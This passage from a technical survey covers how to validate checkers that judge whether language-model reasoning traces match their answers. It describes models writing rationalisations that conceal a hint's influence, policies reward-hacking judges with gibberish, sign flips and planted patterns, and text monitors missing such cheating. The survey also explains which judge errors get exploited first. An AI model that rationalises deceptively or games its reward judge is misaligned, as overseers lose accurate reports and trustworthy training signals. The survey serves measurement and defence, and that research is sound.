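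Collecting more traces would not remove these gaps, because many of the disagreements go in one direction. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, the panel method labelled 883 traces faithful that Sonnet labelled unfaithful, and only 2 were the reverse. In a typical case, the trace mentions that a professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. The phrase search counts the mention as an acknowledgement. Sonnet's label is unfaithful because the trace presents the model's own analysis as the reason for the answer and doesn't acknowledge the hint's influence. Young considers both readings defensible.

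Young's study has no human labels, and such labels would help only if the annotators knew which reading of the criterion to apply. Annotators checking consistency would likewise need to know how to label traces that state no conclusion or support an answer only weakly. Young recommends publishing the judge's full prompt, applying at least two classifiers to the same data and reporting the range of results. Running Sonnet on all 10,276 traces cost $48.99, so a second judge need not be expensive.

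### Running the same checker twice

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge twice whether the conclusion followed in each of 200 traces, and its verdict changed on 21 of them. The second run reversed 15 of the 52 verdicts that the conclusion followed (29%), but only 6 of the other 148 (4%).

If each trace has one right label, at least one of the two runs must be wrong on each of those 21 traces, so the error rate averaged over both runs is at least 5%. It could be much higher, because the runs may also make the same mistakes. Some errors can be found without human labels. Every answer in the sample was wrong, so no trace could have only true premises and a conclusion that followed from them, but GPT-5-mini put 5 traces in that class on the first run and 2 on the second.

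Stability figures can overstate how consistent results are. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of their tests five times each and found that 92.3% of runs gave the test's most common outcome. With two possible outcomes and five runs, this measure cannot fall below 60%, and coin tosses would average 69%.

A very stable checker can be wrong in the same way every time. In a separate analysis of medical questions, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the models that agreed most with their own earlier work were also more likely to repeat mistakes that physicians had identified. This correlation is across only ten models and did not hold across concepts within a single model, but it gives no reason to treat self-agreement as a substitute for accuracy.

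### What a flag means when mismatches are rare

The rarer mismatches are, the fewer of a checker's flags are right. The following table applies the mathematics error rates of the classifier built by Cao and colleagues (75.7% of mismatches caught, 13.9% of consistent pairs wrongly flagged) to 1,000 responses:

| True mismatch rate | Mismatches caught | Mismatches missed | False alarms | Total flags | Flags that are right |
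|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76 | 24 | 125 | 201 | 38% |
| 2% | 15 | 5 | 136 | 151 | 10% |

When the true mismatch rate falls from 10% to 2%, the flagged rate falls only from about 20% to 15%, because most of the flags are false alarms even at the 10% rate. If there were no mismatches, the checker would still flag 13.9% of responses.

How much this matters depends on how people use the flags. If a person reviews each flagged response, nine false alarms for each real mismatch may be acceptable. If a program withholds flagged answers or lowers their reward, most of the answers it penalizes at a 2% mismatch rate would be consistent with their reasoning.

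### Recovering the true rate

If the error rates are known, the calculation can be run backwards. Let $R$ be the share of mismatches that the checker catches, $F$ the share of consistent pairs that it wrongly flags, and $\pi$ the true mismatch rate. The share of responses that it flags is then

$$p = R\pi + F(1 - \pi)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{p - F}{R - F}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists have used it since. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. With the classifier's figures for mathematics, a flagged rate of 20% gives a corrected rate of (0.20 − 0.139) / (0.757 − 0.139), or about 10%.

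The formula gives a negative rate if the share of responses the checker flags is lower than its false-alarm rate. This can happen by chance or because the false-alarm rate came from different data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper raise similar points, and set negative results to zero.

The formula also fails when $R$ and $F$ are nearly equal, that is, when the checker flags mismatches and consistent pairs about equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the estimate then becomes unstable, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies small errors.

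If a checker flags nothing, its flagged rate can't be corrected for the failures it missed. This happened with one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. If a judge has an independent one-in-five chance of catching each failure, it will miss all ten failures in a batch about 11% of the time, so a flagged rate of zero is weak evidence that a small batch is clean. The study also warns against mixing units. It measured recall by type of failure but counted flags by conversational turn, so its corrections are only rough. Similarly, a detection rate for single steps can't be used to correct a mismatch rate for whole responses.

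The hardest mistake to notice is applying error rates measured on one kind of text to another. The classifier built by Cao and colleagues wrongly flags 13.9% of consistent pairs in mathematics but only 2.9% on visual puzzles. If it flags 20% of puzzle responses, the puzzle error rates give an estimated true mismatch rate of 18%, while the mathematics error rates give 10%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the validation sample by the same method as the data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing error rates for another model assumes the judge makes the same errors on both models' outputs. This assumption may fail from one stage of reinforcement learning to the next.

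Small validation sets add another uncertainty. If the flagged rate and the two error rates come from independent samples, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\operatorname{SE}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) + \pi^2 \operatorname{Var}(\hat R) + (1 - \pi)^2 \operatorname{Var}(\hat F)}}{R - F}$$

Suppose researchers estimate the mathematics classifier's error rates from 100 mismatches and 100 consistent pairs labelled by people, then run it on 10,000 responses. A corrected rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it would be barely distinguishable from zero. Labelling 900 more consistent pairs would cut the margin to about 4 points, but labelling 900 more mismatches would hardly reduce it, because $\pi^2$ is small. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for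 the corrected rate and a method for dividing the labelling work to narrow it.

It is often better to label some of the responses whose mismatch rate is in question. If $a$ is the share of flagged responses that are real mismatches and $b$ is the share of passed responses that are, the true rate is

$$\pi = p\,a + (1 - p)\,b$$

This formula does not need error rates from another dataset. In the example with a 10% mismatch rate, $a$ is 38% and $b$ is 3%. Labelling 100 random flagged responses and 100 random passed ones would give a margin of about 3 points, instead of 10 points for the same number of labels. A study that reviews only flagged responses cannot estimate how many mismatches the checker misses.

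### A minimum validation protocol

A study that reports a mismatch rate or trains on a checker's verdicts should do at least the following:

1. Define a mismatch before labelling begins. The definition should cover missing conclusions, unexplained reversals and traces cut off by a length limit. Publish it with the checker's full prompt.
2. Draw random samples of flagged and passed responses from the data that the study measures, with at least 100 of each for every main task. If mismatches are rare, sample more of the passed responses, since 100 of them may contain only two or three misses.
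3. Have two people label every sampled response independently, without seeing the checker's verdict or the answer key. Report their agreement as a kappa, and have a third person settle the disagreements.
4. Report misses and false alarms separately for each task, with confidence intervals, and weight the two samples by their share of all responses. Give the raw flagged rate next to the corrected one.
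5. Test the checker on damaged traces and on the undamaged originals, and run the partial-input tests. Include deleted steps if the checker is supposed to judge support as well as contradiction.
6. Run the checker at least twice on the same responses and report how often its verdict changes in each direction.
7. If the checker supplies a training reward, measure the final result with human labels or with a judge that had no part in building the checker. Repeat the human labelling on responses from the start, middle and end of training, because error rates from the untrained model may no longer apply.

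## Reasoning that fits the answer but did not produce it

Even a perfect consistency checker would pass a sound argument for an answer that the model had already chosen. Angdembay and colleagues give an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model answered E to a multiple-choice algebra problem, which was wrong. When they asked again and added a remark that the answer might be B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B, the correct answer, without mentioning the remark.

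The second trace looks the same as one from a model that found B unaided. A checker that reads only the question, the trace and the answer would have to give both the same verdict, however capable it was. Reading the trace can help only if rationalised traces tend to look different from those that produced the answer, for example because they skip more steps.

The example doesn't prove that the hint caused the answer. The model's answers vary from run to run. Angdembay and colleagues took the problems on which a hint had changed Llama's answer and ran them again without the hint, and Llama solved 59% of them. In some of these cases, the model may have succeeded because it had a second attempt. The researchers therefore claim only that the answer changed when the hint was present and that the trace did not mention the hint.

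Models also rationalise without hints. Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of opposite questions like the one about the Ajay River. By their criteria, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of the pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%. A second, stronger judge agreed with the first about which answer the trace supported on 99.3% of responses, so misread traces are unlikely to explain these rates.

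### What the labels in FaithCoT-Bench mean

Researchers need labelled traces to test detectors of unfaithful reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides over 1,000 traces from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The traces come from 378 questions on logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biomedicine. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful and marked the steps at fault.

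The benchmark recognises two causes of unfaithfulness. In post-hoc reasoning, which accounts for 42% of the unfaithful traces, the model builds its steps to justify an answer it has already chosen. The other 58% are spurious reasoning chains, whose steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. Shen and colleagues divide each cause into four visible signs. The most common are skipped steps and explanations that focus on the chosen option and neglect the others.

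The annotators saw the question, the trace and the answer, but not the model's internal computation. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this computation can't be observed directly and rely on visible signs instead, reasoning that unfaithful reasoning often leaves clues. But a skipped step shows only that the trace is incomplete, since the model may have done that step internally and reported the rest accurately. Conversely, the hinted derivation of B has none of the signs, so an annotator would probably call it faithful. The labels therefore record whether a careful reader finds the reasoning suspicious, which is closer to non-support than to unfaithfulness in the causal sense.

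Some labels are debatable even as judgements of the text. One question asks what "coma" originally stood for. The trace gives the word's origin as the Greek for "deep sleep" and correctly concludes that it never stood for a phrase. The annotators marked this as unfaithful because, in their view, it overturns earlier reasoning without explanation. But a word borrowed from Greek is not an abbreviation, so the conclusion follows from that origin.

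The annotators' agreement was high, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.97, but these figures describe the final labels, after the two annotators had discussed the cases on which they disagreed or had low confidence and discarded those they could not resolve. The kappas therefore don't show how often two people would agree independently. Even perfect agreement would not show that the labels capture what happened inside the model. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that no gold-standard measure of faithfulness exists without ground truth about the model's reasoning.

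Shen and colleagues tested eleven methods on these labels. Random guessing and a measure of the text's fluency served as baselines. Five methods changed the input, for instance by inserting mistakes, removing steps or shuffling the options, and checked whether the answer changed. Two used the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and two prompted a language model to judge the trace. A judge that assessed the whole trace did best overall, with F1 scores from 42% to 79%. The prompt printed in the paper for this judge describes the same two causes and lists the same three labels as the annotators' instructions, so part of the judge's lead may come from applying the same rubric to the same text.

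The judge's average F1 was 74% on traces from Llama and 47% on traces from Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing rationalisations. But some of the decline probably reflects Gemini's smaller share of unfaithful traces, because F1 also falls when positive cases are rarer. Random guessing scored an F1 of 40% on the Llama traces and 23% on the Gemini traces.

### Detecting unfaithfulness in right and wrong answers

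In FaithCoT-Bench, a wrong answer predicts unfaithfulness better than any automatic metric does, but how well it predicts depends on the version of the data. In the release that Angdembay and colleagues analysed in 2026, 69% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers, and answer correctness alone predicted unfaithfulness with an AUROC of 0.696 on the main subset. In the counts that Shen and colleagues published, the share was 52%, and the AUROC would be only about 0.64.

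Angdembay and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o-mini to score each trace for unfaithfulness from 0 to 100 without giving it the correct answer. On all 1,303 labelled traces, the judge reached an AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.703 for knowing whether the answer was wrong. To find out how much of this came from spotting wrong answers, they tested it separately on right and wrong ones:

| Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
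|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.905 | 0.880 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.799 | 0.624 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.724 | 0.604 |
| Biomedicine (HLE-Bio) | 0.714 | 0.636 |
| All | 0.830 | 0.679 |

Within each column, every trace has the same correctness, so correctness can't explain the judge's success. The judge did detect something else, but it was much worse at telling an honest mistake from an unfaithful one. Its score of 0.679 for all wrong answers may also overstate its ability, because it partly reflects differences between the models. Within any one model, the judge scored only 0.60 to 0.66. Algebra looks like an exception, but that result may rest on very few honest mistakes, since Shen and colleagues counted 11.

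The other metrics did worse. On right answers, three of them reached 0.63 to 0.67 after Angdembay and colleagues reversed the direction of two. On wrong answers, none was detectably better than chance. A reviewer who used one of these metrics to select traces would therefore get mostly wrong answers, and couldn't use the metric to tell which of them involved unfaithful reasoning.

The judge's prompt counts steps that don't support the answer as unfaithful, as the annotators did. Its score of 0.830 therefore shows that a language model can often find the flaws a human reader would find, but not how well it would detect hidden causes in traces with no visible flaws, such as the hinted derivation.

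Newer models also miss flaws that are visible in the text. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied correct answers to hard science problems that models reach by guessing or searching instead of deriving them. In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size from the sixth root of the product and tested nearby numbers. Such a trace may be faithful, since it reports what the model did, but it doesn't contain the derivation that the problem was meant to test. Experts found such shortcuts in about 35% of 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a sample deliberately chosen to include many suspected cases. An automatic judge caught 61% of the shortcuts that experts confirmed, ranging from 76% in mathematics to 44% in chemistry.

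### Why removing steps gives the wrong result

One way to avoid relying on a reader is to delete parts of the trace and measure how much the answer depends on them. For a trace $t$ with $T$ steps and an answer $a$, the benchmark's step-removal score is

$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(a \mid t) - P(a \mid t_{-i})\right|$$

where $t_{-i}$ is the trace without step $i$ and $P$ is the probability that the model gives the answer. A high score means that the answer depends on many of the steps, which researchers usually take as a sign of faithful reasoning.

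When the score is used as intended, its AUROC against the human labels is 0.349, so unfaithful traces usually score as more faithful than faithful ones. The AUROC is 0.333 among right answers. Among wrong answers it is 0.470, which is indistinguishable from chance.

Angdembay and colleagues explain this by whether the model can solve the problem without the deleted step. If it can, it fills the gap. It will still answer 48, for example, when the line that multiplies 12 boxes by 4 pencils is deleted. The score is then low even though the reasoning was genuine. If the model could not have solved the problem otherwise, the written argument may be all that leads it to the answer, so deleting a step makes a large difference. On this account, the score measures how much the answer depends on the text, whether or not the reasoning is honest.

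The explanation fits the hint-induced traces well. With the hint removed from the prompt, the trace is the main thing pointing to the hinted answer, and hint-induced traces again tend to score higher than genuine ones, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen2.5. But Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that this is not fully independent support, because their genuine traces came from problems the model had solved unaided, so low scores were expected.

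This explanation fits the annotated traces less well, because they involved no hint. If a model already favoured an answer before it wrote the trace, it should still favour that answer when a step is missing. The average scores suggest a simpler explanation, that the score may mainly separate questions the model finds easy from those on which it is unsure. Faithful traces with right answers averaged 0.230, while the other three groups had higher and similar averages (0.405 for unfaithful traces with right answers, 0.371 for honest mistakes and 0.397 for unfaithful mistakes). When a model is unsure, deleting a step would sway it more easily, and it would probably also write traces with more visible flaws.

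### Building test cases

Human labels are scarce, so researchers often create unfaithful traces themselves. The simplest way is to give a model the correct answer and instruct it to write a convincing argument for it. Angdembay and colleagues did this with seven open models and compared the results with genuine solutions. For a second set, they took problems a model had answered wrongly, asked them again with a hint towards the right answer, and kept the traces in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. On mathematics, this produced 185 traces from Llama and 70 from Qwen2.5.

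They used probes to test whether these traces resemble the ones that people marked as unfaithful. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a response from the model's internal activations. If a probe trained on the constructed traces also works on the annotated ones, the two sets have something in common inside the model.

Probes trained on the instructed rationalisations did not transfer. On Llama's annotated wrong answers, their AUROC averaged 0.431 over the model's layers. Probes trained on the hint-induced traces averaged 0.616, which is modest but statistically significant. A probe trained on the same hint labels but given only the question scored 0.413, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the transfer. For Qwen2.5, probes trained on the mathematics hints failed, while probes trained on hints for logic questions reached 0.553.

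It is unclear why the probes transferred significantly only to annotated traces with wrong answers, since every hint-induced trace ends in a right answer. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that in both groups the written reasoning did not lead to the answer the model would have reached by itself, but this is a guess for the annotated traces.

They conclude that instructed rationalisations are poor test data, because a detector could learn to recognise them and still fail on the cases that people identify. That is a good reason not to use them alone. But in an instructed rationalisation the answer certainly came before the argument, whereas the reader who annotated a trace only suspected that it did. The failure to transfer could therefore be due to problems with the annotations as much as with the instructed traces.

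Hint-induced traces are a reasonable compromise because the model is trying to solve the problem and the evidence comes from a change in its answer, not a reader's impression. But a single comparison isn't enough to check them, since only 47 of the 185 problems from Llama still had wrong answers after two more attempts without the hint. A test set limited to such problems would be smaller but much more convincing.

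### How early the answer is fixed

If a model already has its answer, it should be able to give it before it finishes its reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to detect individual responses in which a model exploits a flaw in its training reward.

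They cut the trace at several points, force an answer at each and record the average reward. If $R(p)$ is the average reward after a share $p$ of the trace, the score is the area under the curve:

$$S = \int_0^1 R(p)\,dp$$

A response scores about 0.9 if the model can earn the full reward after a tenth of the trace, and about 0.1 if it needs nine tenths. Wang and colleagues flag a response if its score exceeds the model's average score before training.

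The researchers trained models on mathematics and programming tasks with deliberate loopholes to create cases with known causes. In one mathematics setting, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The researchers labeled the responses by changing that number to a wrong answer and checking whether the model failed. These labels are better evidence of cause than a reader's opinion because they come from an intervention.

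For a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way, the score reached an F1 of nearly 100% on mathematics, compared with about 70% for a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the traces. On programming, the score reached about 60%, compared with under 10% for a 32-billion-parameter monitor. The traces contained little evidence that the monitor could use. In one trace, the model reaches a wrong intermediate result and appears to correct itself, but when forced to answer early, it already gives the number from the prompt.

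In another setting, the reward also accepted any negative number, and some models kept their reasoning intact but put a minus sign in front of the final answer. The text monitor did especially badly here. But the answer contradicts the trace's conclusion, so a checker that compared the two should catch it. A monitor that looks for signs of cheating therefore cannot replace a consistency checker.

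The main limit of the method is that an early answer can have an innocent explanation. Wang and colleagues designed it for problems that require extended reasoning and warn that a model may guess the answer to a multiple-choice question from the options. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, models often had their final answer long before the trace revealed it, while on harder questions the answer developed along with the trace. By contrast, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that small Qwen models working on school mathematics could give the right answer after the first step in fewer than 5% of cases.

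Even on tasks where reasoning matters, part of the trace may be redundant. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often switch from tentative guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the trace ends. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. A model that keeps writing after it has solved the problem would get a high score from Wang and colleagues' method even if it hadn't cheated. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting for this by measuring the trained model on clean questions too. Their method also assumes that the model wasn't exploiting the loophole before training, since earlier exploitation would raise the threshold and hide later cases.

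An early answer does not by itself make a trace unfaithful, as the 2023 study points out. A model could settle on an answer first and then accurately describe how it reached that answer.

### Probing the model's activations

Researchers can use probes to look for a chosen answer before the model has written anything. Cox and colleagues trained probes on five small models to predict the final answer from activations just before the trace. The AUROC was at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms and social norms, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found changed the models' answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction, which suggests that the probe's direction influences the answer. But the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may partly have changed the choice of answer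 word directly. Pushing had little effect in the one reasoning model they tested.

An answer that a probe can predict is not necessarily final. On the anachronism questions, where the probes were almost perfect, replacing the trace with a misleading one changed more than half of each model's answers. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) argues more generally that finding an answer in the activations doesn't show that the model has decided on it.

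Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used probes to detect the influence of hints. They asked three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion. They labelled a model's reasoning as motivated if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, and as aligned if it chose that option either way. For most hint types, they excluded traces that mentioned the hint.

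A probe applied at the end of the trace distinguished the two groups better than GPT-5-nano, which read the hinted prompt, the trace and the answer. A probe applied before the trace did about as well as GPT-5-nano. In a broader test that included responses that resisted the hint, probes applied before the trace had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82. A developer could use such a probe to stop a response before the model writes the rationalisation.

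The comparison favours the probes, because Mirtaheri and Belkin trained them on labelled examples with the same kinds of hints, while GPT-5-nano is a small model that was given only a prompt. Angdembay and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a text classifier on the same labels as the probes. On their hint-induced mathematics traces, the classifier scored 0.61 for Llama and 0.75 for Qwen2.5, while the probes scored 0.75 and 0.84. The activations therefore seem to contain information that the text lacks, although a stronger text classifier might narrow the gap.

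Probes also need labelled examples and access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models. They may fail to generalise from one kind of unfaithfulness to another. On the annotated traces, Angdembay and colleagues' probes detected unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers in Llama, with an AUROC of 0.67, and behind right answers in Qwen2.5, with an AUROC of 0.70. A probe trained on either kind was no better than chance on the other.

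A probe may be most useful alongside a judge that reads the text. On 144 of Llama's wrong answers, the judge's and the probe's scores were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that they detect different things. The judge alone had an AUROC of 0.60, and averaging the two scores gave 0.70.

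## Errors on unusual text, and which of them training exploits

Most tests of checkers use text that models ordinarily write. But a policy in training can write anything, and reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more common. A checker that supplies a reward therefore also has to be accurate on text that almost never appears in a test set.

### What robustness means

A checker is robust if its verdict changes when, and only when, an edit changes whether the trace is consistent with the answer. For example, rewriting the traffic cone trace in more formal language should not change the verdict, but the one-word edit that reverses the trace's conclusion should.

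Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define a measure for each requirement. For a judge $J$, an input $x$ and an edit $e$,

$$\text{invariance} = P\left[J(e(x)) = J(x)\right] \text{ for preserving edits}$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P\left[J(e(x)) \neq J(x)\right] \text{ for reversing edits}$$

A checker that passes everything has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the opposite scores. Both checkers average 0.5, which is why Chen and colleagues report the two measures separately. The measures only make sense alongside ordinary accuracy, because a checker that flagged every consistent pair and passed every mismatch would score perfectly on both.

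Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Three people decided which edits changed what a claim asserts. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict 21% of the time. The researchers had set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. A different threshold could have caught more overreaching edits, but it would also have changed more verdicts on harmless ones. The test used scientific claims rather than reasoning traces, but it shows that a judge can seem stable because it overlooks real changes.

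Harmless edits can also be hard to make. Chen and colleagues dropped edits that added padding or elaboration because the annotators could not agree on whether these left a claim unchanged. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a test suite for language-model judges, includes both edits that reverse the correct label and harmless ones (paraphrases and changes of layout).

Judges of mathematical reasoning can also fail on harmless edits. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) found that open models with accurate grades on standard algebra solutions often failed when the solutions were rewritten with the same logic. Fine-tuning made some models more robust but could also lower their accuracy on the standard solutions.

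### Accuracy on ordinary text and on the worst text

Ordinary accuracy is an average over the texts in a test set. For a training reward, the worst kind of text that the policy might write matters more. If $y(x)$ is the correct verdict, $D$ the test set and $f$ any kind of text within the policy's reach, the two error rates are

$$P_{x \sim D}\left[J(x) \neq y(x)\right] \quad \text{and} \quad \max_f P_{x \sim f}\left[J(x) \neq y(x)\right]$$

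*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured both kinds of error. Its judges compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, not with the policy's reasoning trace, so they are not consistency checkers.

Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges on 14 patterns of empty or irrelevant response, such as stray symbols, random characters and bare claims of correctness. They paired a typical text for each pattern with 471 problems. None of these texts answers the problem, so every acceptance is an error. They also tested six of the judges on 1,000 of the policy's ordinary answers, half right and half wrong. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers, was between 0.93 and 0.99.

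This accuracy predicted the errors on unusual text poorly. A small judge called xVerify had a balanced accuracy of 0.985 and accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a balanced accuracy of 0.987 but accepted one pattern on 86% of problems. The largest judge, with 35 billion parameters, rejected almost everything except one pattern, which it accepted on 85% of problems.

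An ordinary test set cannot reveal such errors because it hardly contains the patterns. Before any special training, the policy produced the patterns in 19 of 174,760 responses, so a judge that accepted all 19 would lose only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that accuracy scores may not match a reward model's performance in training, and that many reward models do poorly on unfamiliar subjects and formats.

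Thirteen of the 14 patterns come from Huang, Zeng and colleagues' *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). The researchers saw two of these patterns emerge during training. They fine-tuned a judge to recognise correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with it. After about 450 training iterations, the policy began to write symbols and gibberish, and its reward rose while GPT-4o's grades for its responses fell. The policy's best average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 55.6%. A policy trained with the original, less accurate judge showed no such exploitation and reached 57.3%.

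Judges that gave their verdict immediately were more robust than judges that reasoned first. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a policy with a larger version of xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades. They suggest that the text a judge writes before its verdict gives a misleading response more chance to influence that verdict. If so, a classifier that writes no text, like the one Cao and colleagues built, should be less vulnerable than a checker that reasons first. But xVerify was also trained on different data from the other judges, which could explain part of its advantage.

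The acceptance rates do not carry over to consistency checkers, which have different prompts and a different task. An irrelevant trace names no option, so the extraction method that Lin and colleagues use should penalise it. The checker that Xiao and colleagues use replies YES by default, so it could pass the same trace. Consistency checkers also face an added difficulty because the policy writes both of the texts they compare, whereas a reference-based judge has a fixed reference answer.

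### Predicting the first exploit

A policy can learn to exploit an error only if it sometimes writes the text in question and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two rates into a measure called exposure. If the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, produces a pattern at rate $p$ and has it accepted at rate $m$, then

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot m$$

This is the expected number of rewarded responses of that kind per step. The calculation doesn't depend on what the judge compares, so it also works for a consistency checker.

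In the study, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 32 problems, or 256 per step. The following figures come from two runs with the same judge, each with two planted patterns:

| Run | Pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

For pattern A, for example, 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 is about 3.3. In run 1, the policy exploited A first, although the judge accepted B more often than A. In run 2, it exploited B first, although it initially wrote C more often than B.

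Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns because the policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote them. At its natural rate, all 14 patterns together would have been rewarded at most once every 36 steps. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy. The judge's error rates stayed the same, so the researchers could isolate the effect of how often the policy wrote each pattern.

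They then ran GRPO for 300 steps in each of 36 main runs, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted responses of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern with the highest judge error rate was exploited first in 6 of those runs, and the pattern the policy wrote most often was first in 2.

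Exposure has a smaller advantage in predicting whether a pattern gets exploited at all. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, it predicted this with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the judge's error rate alone. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers had an AUROC of 0.379, worse than guessing. For example, the fine-tuned judge from the earlier study was more accurate on ordinary answers than its base model, but it accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the base model. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the base model in one.

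The 12 successes are less independent than they look, because the runs started from only three versions of the policy. But Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. Six of these used new versions of the policy, one per run, and had two planted patterns. Predictions based on exposure correctly identified the first pattern exploited in all six. In the other four runs, a rule rejected one pattern outright, and the predictions were correct in three. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the policy exploited another. Fixing one error at a time may therefore help little.

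Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will start. In the main runs, the first exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards when exploitation began, so doubling its exposure roughly halved the time to exploitation. A developer can estimate exposure from a few thousand responses. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 samples, the policy probably writes it less than 0.075% of the time, which limits its exposure to about 0.19 at 256 responses per step. In the main runs, the policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

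However, exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. A developer also has to know which patterns to look for, and a more capable policy might find others.

The main limit is that the researchers planted the patterns. In three control runs without planted patterns, the policies exploited no errors within 300 steps. The study therefore shows which available error a policy exploits first, but not how often policies find such errors by themselves. The 7-billion-parameter policy trained by Huang, Zeng and colleagues did find some that nobody had planted, so the controls are weak evidence that larger models or longer training would be safe.

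### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Every exploit in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, seven had exploitation only on the hard set, and none had it only on the easy set. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures of up to 9.4, far above the level that led to exploitation on hard problems.

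The likely reason is that GRPO scores each response against the rest of its group. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$, an accepted response gets the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where the factor 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and 65% on easy ones. These rates give advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7. An accepted exploit therefore moved the policy much more on a hard problem, where it was often the only rewarded response in its group.

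Rejected responses matter too. A pattern that the judge accepts at rate $m$ receives a positive advantage when it passes and a negative one when it fails. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, its average advantage is

$$m \cdot \frac{1-q}{\sigma} - (1-m) \cdot \frac{q}{\sigma} = \frac{m-q}{\sigma}$$

Training makes a pattern more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average response. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time becomes more common on hard problems, where the average acceptance rate is 20%, and slightly less common on easy ones, where the average is 65%. When Lyu and colleagues replaced exposure with a score that accounts for this, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

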